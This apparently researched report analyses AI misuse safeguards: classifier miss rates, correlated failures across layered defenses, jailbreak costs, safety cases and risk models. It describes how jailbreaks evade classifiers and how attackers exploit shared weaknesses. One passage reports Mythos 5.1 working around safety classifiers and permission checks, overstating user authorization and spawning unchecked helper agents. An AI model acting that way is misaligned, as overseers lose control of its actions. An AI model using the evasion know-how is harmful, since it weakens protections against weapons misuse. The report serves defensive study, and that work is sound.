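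Anthropic's rules on data retention could eventually improve the evidence. Since the launch of Fable 5, the company has required business customers to let it keep traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days. This gives its staff time to search for attacks spread across many requests and to find false alarms. The requirement has a commercial cost, and Anthropic has since announced a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls.

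### Holding back new models

In November 2026, unlike in June, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also argued that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic paused because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

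This pause in releases is separate from the six-week delay in the headlines, which concerns the training of the next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Ending the pause depends on better classifiers, and it has no fixed end date.

The decision does not imply that the classifiers had become worse, because a miss rate that was acceptable for the old model may be too high for a new one that can do more damage with each harmful answer. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again, as it did for Fable 5, but it may have decided that a wider margin would block too much useful work or would not stop the attacks that worried the company most.

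Amodei did not publish the standard or explain how far the classifiers fell short of it, so outsiders can't check whether they meet it when releases resume. Still, delaying a product is expensive, so the decision is more credible evidence of the company's doubts than a general warning would be.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

On June 26, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for AI Safety reports that the US government had asked for a staggered release, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

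The two cases suggest that red-teaming results did not determine which models reached the public. Fable 5 went offline because of a narrow bypass, although no tester had found a universal jailbreak for it. GPT-5.6 launched in July even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. The comparison is imperfect, because UK AISI's testers had unusual access to OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI kept adding protections. But the severity of the known jailbreaks does not easily explain the two outcomes.

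The Google and xAI filter results discussed earlier come from test sets, not live traffic. For example, xAI's miss rates for Grok 4.1 don't show how often the filter interrupted ordinary users.

GAO's covert tests in spring 2026 are more informative about misses, and they cover all four companies. The investigators used ordinary accounts and knew that their own requests served a simulated attack, so the tests worked much like planting harmful exchanges in live traffic. OpenAI later reviewed the ChatGPT responses, knowing the user's real purpose, and found three failures. Counts made by a developer with that knowledge are rare. The review covered the whole system, so some of the failures may have been errors by the main model that no classifier was designed to catch.

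### Failures that come to light later

Some misuse becomes visible only when a company looks at many exchanges together. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. If the accusation is correct, Claude answered a very large number of these requests before Anthropic made the misuse public. Anthropic may not have been screening all of that traffic for distillation, so the exchanges can't all be counted as classifier failures. Individual requests of this kind can also look ordinary, which leaves little to detect for a classifier that scores one exchange at a time.

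Other failures are unrelated to a classifier's accuracy. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

The main model can also cause failures without a malicious user. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with a few in which it started helper agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. But an agent that treats a block as an obstacle may keep looking for a way past it, much as a persistent attacker would, even when the user hasn't asked it to.

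## How the errors of several layers combine

Developers layer several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how often the layers miss the same harmful requests. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing.

### Correlated misses

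Most real cases fall between these extremes. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of harmful requests that both miss is

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same requests. The formula is exact only when both layers check the same input, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

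| Correlation | Joint miss rate, each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate, each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation matters more when the layers have low miss rates. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of the weaker pair, but it multiplies the stronger pair's by 11. Multiplying two low miss rates can therefore give an estimate that is far too low, even when the correlation looks small.

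The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If there were also a one in 1,000 chance that all ten failed for the same reason, they would fail together about 10 million times as often.

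### Why layers miss the same requests

Some harmful requests are harder to recognize than others, and this alone makes the errors of different layers correlated. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each of two layers misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, both layers miss 3.25% of all harmful requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

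Shared training also makes the layers' errors overlap more. Anthropic fine-tuned the input and output classifiers of its 2025 chemical-weapons system from the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and generated their training data from the same constitution. If the constitution leaves out a type of harm, neither classifier learns to catch it. In the 2026 experiments, the activation probe learned from scores a text classifier had given the training examples, so it may have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes.

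Guard models from different makers can share weaknesses too, because developers often use safety-trained language models to produce the guards' training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined nine guard models from six families for one shortcut that guards can learn from such data, which is to rely on the wording of refusals. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable to it.

Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, but also for more accurate models, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*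 (2025) also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, in a study of 130 models that compared only models from different developers.

These studies tested general question answering, not the detection of weapons requests. If the trend holds for classifiers, their errors will overlap more as the underlying models improve. The joint miss rate could still fall, because better models make fewer errors.

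Correlated errors were a problem in software before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. In a recent version of the experiment with AI-written programs, a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

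### Blocking by any layer, and cascades

A second layer reduces misses only if it can block a request that the first layer has passed. When any layer can block, every request has to get past all of them, so fewer harmful requests get through but more harmless ones are blocked.

In a cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. That is lower than the rate for either stage alone, but the cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because both stages have to flag the same harmless exchange.

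The table compares the two arrangements for these layers, assuming false-positive rates of 5% for the first layer and 1% for the second.

| Arrangement | Errors | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer may block | Independent | 0.1% | 5.95% |
| Either layer may block | Overlap as much as possible | 2% | 5% |
| Cascade | Independent | 6.9% | 0.05% |
| Cascade | Overlap as much as possible | 5% | 1% |

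Overlapping misses are a problem when either layer can block an exchange on its own. In a cascade they help slightly, because the first stage then misses only exchanges that the second would have missed anyway. But overlapping false alarms hurt a cascade. In this example, they raise the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.05% to 1%.

Real systems combine the two arrangements. Anthropic's classifiers form a cascade, but the main model can still refuse a request that the cascade passes. The cascade is also less strict than the one in the table. It averages the scores of its two stages, so a high enough score from the probe can block an exchange that the text classifier alone would narrowly clear.

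Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in an earlier version of the system low so that the stage would miss few attacks. It flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red teaming and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first stage could still miss a larger share of new kinds of attack than of known ones.

### The main model and its classifiers

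The best-known test of a main model together with its classifiers is the 2025 chemical-weapons test described earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. So about 5% of the attempts that beat the main model (4.4 ÷ 86) also got past the classifiers.

This figure doesn't show whether the errors were correlated, because Anthropic did not publish the classifiers' miss rate on attempts that the main model refused. If that rate was also about 5%, the errors were independent. If it was zero, the classifiers missed only attempts that the main model also failed to refuse.

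As newer main models get better at refusing, the correlation between their errors and their classifiers' errors becomes one of the most important unknowns in the system. It hardly matters for a main model that fails 86% of the time, because the joint miss rate is close to the classifiers' own miss rate. But suppose a main model fails on 2.7% of jailbreaks, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's set of older biology attacks, and its classifiers miss 5%. Both would fail on 0.14% of attempts if their errors were independent, but on 2.7%, 20 times as many, if the classifiers missed every attack that the main model failed on.

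In the replay of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty program, the input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attempts that got past the main model, and the output classifier stopped only three in four of the rest. The output classifier may have been weaker, or the remaining attempts may have been harder for either classifier to catch. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block requests that would make an answer hard for the output classifier to classify, to try to make the two complementary.

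*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured this more directly in three models, using languages with little training text. Some harmful prompts still got answers after an intervention that made the models refuse more. A classifier had flagged 68% of these prompts as harmful for Qwen, 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma, so blocking flagged prompts would have stopped those shares of the remaining failures. These prompts were harder than average because the intervention had already corrected the clearer cases, but the spread shows that a result for one main model predicts little about the next.

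False alarms by the main model and its classifiers also add up. Of 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that the model would have answered. The classifiers nearly doubled the share of these conversations that got no answer, although the increase across all Claude.ai traffic was only 0.38 percentage points.

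### Measured overlap between pairs of layers

Few studies report how often two layers miss the same item. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports this for layers that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which a correct system would block. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

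The table also includes the request and answer checks of OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6. The correlations for these two checks follow from OpenAI's recall figures, assuming an exchange counts as caught when either check flags it.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | About 0 |
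| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| OpenAI monitor, biology | 12.3% and 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.39 |
| OpenAI monitor, cybersecurity | 25.1% and 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a realistic example for two layers based on language models, and may even be too low in cybersecurity.

Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of equivalent independent layers:

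equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the pattern list with one judge is worth about 2.1. Even four judges together are worth only 1.65 to 1.8, depending on whether sending an action to a human reviewer counts as catching it. Pairing judges from different companies brought little improvement.

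A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern list's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But every panel of three judges had already caught all the actions that the new patterns caught, so the combined system was no safer.

The pattern list's good result rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang concludes that the test found no correlation but did not establish independence. The list also missed 53% of a set of actions that its patterns weren't written for. An independent layer with a 50% miss rate can only halve the number of failures. Pattern lists would probably do worse still on weapons questions, which people can phrase in far more ways than a computer command.

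For weapons, the closest published evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared a probe with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of its size. They tested all three on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attempts were not used in training. Although all three had learned from similar data, the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the larger text classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

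The team tuned the weights of each combination on the test data, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. A more serious limitation is that they compared how the classifiers rank inputs, not how often they miss the same ones, so their correlation can't be used in the formula above. They also didn't measure the overlap between the probe and the main model's refusals. Because the probe uses the main model's internal state, a jailbreak that changes how the main model represents a request could weaken the probe and the refusals at once.

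### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers of safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The layers included a guard model, two activation probes and two text filters, and any layer could stop a request. The researchers ran automated attacks on 100 harmful requests, three times each, and checked 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

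| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six layers | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided almost all the protection. Adding the other six layers reduced attack success from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance, but more than tripled the share of harmless requests refused. Most developers would do better to improve the guard model than to add the other layers.

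Tests of the individual layers made the stack look more reliable than it was. Without the guard model, 47% of attacks had succeeded against each of the other six layers separately, but 57% succeeded when the attack targeted all six together. When the seven layers were tested separately, at least one refused 60% of harmless requests. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no layer had refused on its own. Some layers change the prompt or the main model's instructions, which affects what the later layers receive and how the main model responds.

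Much of what looks like a shared weakness between safeguards may come from the requests and the main model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, about 71% of the correlation among the six weaker layers disappeared. No two layers' failures were measurably more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack without safeguards. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation.

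Both main models are small and several years old, and most of the layers were far weaker than the classifiers that guard frontier models, so the percentages probably don't apply to frontier models. Testers still need to attack the assembled system, because no calculation from separate tests would have predicted the 23 extra refusals.

### Attackers who adapt

All these correlations are averages over a fixed set of requests, but an attacker chooses what to send. In the earlier example with well-disguised requests, 3.25% of harmful requests overall get past both layers, but 30% of the disguised ones do. An attacker who discovers which requests are hard to recognize will send only those, and will succeed at about nine times the average rate.

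Two layers can also share a small weakness even when the measured correlation between their errors is low. A weakness that affects one test item in 100,000 will hardly change the correlation, and most test sets won't include an example of it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Average-case measurements are still useful for comparing designs, but they give only an upper limit on security.

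Independence between layers is also less valuable when attackers can tell which layer blocked them. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker guessing blindly would need about 10,000 attempts to get past both, but one who could tell which layer stopped each attempt and work on the layers separately might need only about 200. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer acted, although harmless users then learn less about why they were blocked.

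Which layer looks strong can depend on the attack. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack cut the success rate from 74% to 3% under one automated attack, but only from 22% to 19% under another. A correlation between layers' errors measured under the first attack would therefore be of little use for predicting how their errors combine under the second.

A change that gets a request past one layer may make another layer more likely to flag it, or make the main model's answer less useful. The attacker's success rate could then be lower than the product of the layers' miss rates, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent, but testing this requires attacking the whole system.

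### Implementation faults

A classifier can judge an exchange correctly and still fail to block the output. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty program, a programming error let users receive up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged an exchange. A recall test would have counted those answers as caught.

Some harmful text can get out even when the software works as designed, because an output classifier can't detect harm until part of the answer has been generated. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared. Counting every block as a success would have overstated the protection by about 1.2 percentage points.

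Faults in shared software are especially damaging because they can disable several layers at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting particle-physics experiments, separates it from the layers' independent failures. If q is the probability of a fault that disables both layers, then

joint failure rate = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂.

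If two independent classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.01%. If a fault disables both for one request in 1,000, the combined miss rate rises to 0.11%, 11 times as high. Perfect classifiers would only lower it to 0.1%, so fixing the fault would help far more than further training.

The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was an extreme case. A single setting caused it, so more classifiers behind the same setting would not have helped. The main model's refusals did not depend on that setting, which is a good reason to keep some protection outside the classifier system.

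Cunningham and colleagues write that bugs in infrastructure "can create effective jailbreaks" and recommend testing the complete system in every environment where it runs. Such tests should also confirm which model is running. In Yang's study, the provider used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model-name field in the response. A developer that uses an outside model as a safety layer could likewise depend on a version it has never tested.

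## The argument that layered defenses are enough

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as their predecessors were. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, and if its extra safeguards failed completely, the public would have abilities that Anthropic had decided to restrict. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so to justify a release it has to argue that several imperfect safeguards are good enough together.

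### Five premises

The argument, pieced together from developers' safety documents, has five premises:

1. The main threat comes from people without expertise, who would need many reliable answers to build a weapon.
2. Only a universal jailbreak would give them those answers.
3. Universal jailbreaks take a lot of skill and time to find.
4. A jailbroken model gives worse answers.
5. Account monitoring and fast repairs limit the harm from the jailbreaks that people do find.

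Anthropic has come closest to making the whole argument in public. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In the announcement, Anthropic said these protections were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from getting single, commonly available facts. In a later safeguards report, it named "highly effective universal jailbreaks" as the most concerning technique, meaning those that extract detailed, accurate information for most questions in a domain.

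OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same general logic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that every member of this industry body has published a safety framework with capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold needs additional safeguards if it could otherwise enable serious harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including all three companies.

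The table shows the main figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for each premise.

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts are the main threat | Trials with a small number of experts | None known |
| They need a universal jailbreak | 0.6% chance of ten detailed answers in a row, in a simple model | None known |
| Universal jailbreaks are costly | None in 1,736 hours of testing | One in six hours (GPT-5.5, cybersecurity) |
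| Jailbroken models answer worse | Accuracy losses from under 5% to 56% | 10% of hacking tasks solved with the best jailbreak from its own search |
| Monitoring and repair limit the rest | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked | All verified serious jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 blocked after fixes |

OpenAI's 10% figure doesn't measure how much the jailbreak weakened the model, because a safeguard may have caused some of the other tasks to fail. Google has published miss rates for its research probes, but apparently no comparable figures for how long Gemini resists expert attackers or how much a jailbreak weakens it.

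### Who the safeguards are meant to stop

Anthropic's "non-experts" have some technical training. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's risk assessment, describes CB-1 models as those that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached this level, and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Someone with a science degree already knows some of the steps and can spot some wrong answers, so they may need fewer answers than the argument assumes.

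A second category, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team needs to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not fall into this category. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, objected that this conclusion depends mostly on tests with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If Anthropic is wrong, the first two premises no longer cover the main threat, because a skilled team could benefit from a few good answers and has the resources to keep trying for them.

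The second premise is also weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. A single exploit for widely used software can cause great damage, and whoever gets it may need no further help. Anthropic accepts this in its rules for rating jailbreaks, which allow a narrow or unreliable technique to get a high rating if it reveals a serious enough flaw. Finding no universal jailbreak is therefore less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

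A user may not need a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a well-guarded model can still contribute to misuse by answering questions that look innocent.

### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

Many jailbreaks make a request harder to recognize, which can also make it harder for the main model to answer well. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the "jailbreak tax".

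The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 56% and 34%. The first attack reduced the score to 32.3%, only slightly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. But they warned that attackers could probably develop new attacks that preserve more of the model's ability.

The size of the loss matters a great deal in a long task. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and can't tell when one is wrong. The table assumes the model is right 90% of the time without a jailbreak and its errors are independent.

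| Relative loss from the jailbreak | Accuracy per answer | Chance of ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 21% |
| 34% | 59.4% | 0.5% |
| 56% | 39.6% | 0.01% |

The jailbreak tax would be a strong safeguard on its own if losses were similar to those on Opus 4, but with a loss of 5% it would stop fewer than half of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded.

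More recent results are closer to 5%. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how their 28 jailbreaks affected accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, the jailbroken models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge. But when allowed to reason at length, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5, an older model, without a jailbreak on all five tests, so an attacker could get better answers from it than from the older model in normal use.

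The strongest attack in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method. Three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy under this attack, and Anthropic's deployed biology classifier failed to block it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts. Some of the more complicated jailbreaks also got past the classifier on 52% to 92% of the prompts, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy. The automated method largely avoids this trade-off. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not weaken the model any further.

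Zhu and colleagues' figures of 92% to 100% count every exchange that the classifier did not block. These could include some where the main model refused or gave a useless answer, so the attack may have obtained harmful help less often than the figures suggest. They measured the loss of accuracy separately, on harmless test questions. The sample is also small. A result of 23 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 99%.

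The jailbreak tax may still be substantial for longer practical work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate the loss on the work a weapons project would need. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on a meaningful loss of ability. Their advice is more credible because it removes a premise from their own employer's argument.

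### Finding jailbreaks and repairing them

Automation also weakens the third premise. Human testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's latest published system, but a single run of Zhu and colleagues' automated search produced 135 versions of their attack. Reusing such a method could take far less skill than inventing it, which requires experts. The hours that human testers need are therefore a poor guide to the effort an attack takes once a method is public.

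If jailbreaks become easier to find and degrade the model's answers less, the argument depends more on monitoring and repair. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that the company removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude. By then, its bounty program had turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched it and paid the finder $25,000. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a new team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

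There is some evidence that monitoring catches real misuse. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic reported that it had blocked cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases don't show what share of misuse the company catches, just as reviewing flagged exchanges doesn't show a classifier's recall, because neither includes the misuse that went undetected.

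A developer can start fixing a jailbreak only once it knows about the jailbreak and agrees that it matters. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, has found that developers dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

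Anthropic's contractor platforms are a more worrying example, because the company took eleven months to discover that its biology classifiers were off there. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access during that time. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many had no screening that could have stopped even the CB-1 group. Classifiers, flag logging and user vetting are supposed to be separate layers, but here they were all weak at the same time. The gap apparently did no harm, but a fast repair process helps little until someone notices the fault.

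### What a full safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For a weak model, the argument can be that it isn't capable of causing the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops this argument for cyberattacks. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities must instead show that the safeguards work.

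The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

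Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned this guidance into a worked example with staff from the institute. Their imaginary developer has to show that the model does not raise expected harm above a fixed threshold. It supports this with four main claims:

- The model could cause harm on that scale only by helping novices along one known route.
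- Tests of the safeguards overestimate the risk, if anything, rather than underestimate it.
- The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

The last claim would have been false on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The second claim requires testers who are more skilled than the novices they represent, have at least the same resources and are paid well for succeeding. Clymer and colleagues also don't have to assume that jailbroken models give worse answers. They grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), so any loss of quality lowers the grade.

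The developers' argument differs most in its threshold, because a risk that is "very low but not negligible" can't pass or fail a numerical test. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of Anthropic's current framework, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because the company asks only for a "strong argument" and can change the policy at any time.

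Outsiders would also need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish test results from before and after adding safeguards, and finds that most report only one or the other. Without both, outsiders can't calculate how much risk the safeguards are supposed to remove.

### From a miss rate to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues estimate yearly risk as

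risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. They calculate this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

Safeguards reduce risk in this calculation by costing attackers time. Someone who would reach a certain chance of success after t hours with an unguarded model now needs t + E hours, where E is the time spent getting around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues measure E by having red teamers work through a set of harmful requests. A classifier's miss rate gives a rough estimate of it:

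s = miss rate × P(main model gives a useful answer to a missed request)

E = r × [τ ÷ s + b × (1 − s) ÷ (s × k)]

Here s is the chance that one attempt succeeds, r is the number of answers the attacker needs, and τ is the time per attempt. The developer bans an account after k failed attempts, and the attacker needs time b to get a new one.

Consider an example with invented numbers. An attacker needs 50 answers, and each attempt takes five minutes. Every ten failures lead to a ban, which delays the attacker by eight hours. The main model gives a useful answer to half the requests that the classifier misses, so 5% of attempts succeed if the classifier misses 10% of requests, and 1% succeed if it misses 2%. The whole project takes 3,000 hours without AI and 1,000 hours with an unguarded model. The share of attackers willing to spend more than t hours is e^(−t/500).

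| Situation | Hours spent on evasion | Total hours | Attackers who persist long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Unguarded model | 0 | 1,000 | 13.5% |
| Classifier misses 10% | 843 | 1,843 | 2.5% |
| Classifier misses 2% | 4,377 | 5,377 | 0.2% (quicker without AI) |
| Attacker finds a universal jailbreak in 100 hours | 104 | 1,104 | 11.0% |
| Attacker copies a universal jailbreak | 4 | 1,004 | 13.4% |

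Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 2% removes the added risk in this example, because working without the model becomes quicker. But the miss rate hardly matters once someone has a universal jailbreak that the classifier doesn't recognize. A developer therefore needs to estimate both how often ordinary attempts get through and how likely it is that a working universal jailbreak is in circulation.

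Account bans cause most of the delay, 760 of the 843 hours at the 10% miss rate. Without them, 11.5% of attackers would persist long enough, instead of 2.5%. A classifier can therefore reduce risk more by identifying accounts to ban than by blocking individual answers, if banned users can't easily open new accounts. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues include identity checks among their safeguards.

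The miss rate in the formula has to be measured against people trying to get past the classifier, not on a fixed test set like the one OpenAI used for its biology monitor.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold because the attackers still had a long project to complete, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. That response would be too late for harm that takes only days to carry out, as some cyberattacks might, and they do not solve that problem. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK institute presents it as one possible way to link test results to release decisions.

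### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Developers also need a quicker way to decide how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, a company and a government disagreed about how serious the same bypass was. Soon after the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

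| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and prompting skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Many retries by a skilled user | Works on the first or second try |
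| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level afterwards but not lower it. They might raise it if there is no quick fix, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous.

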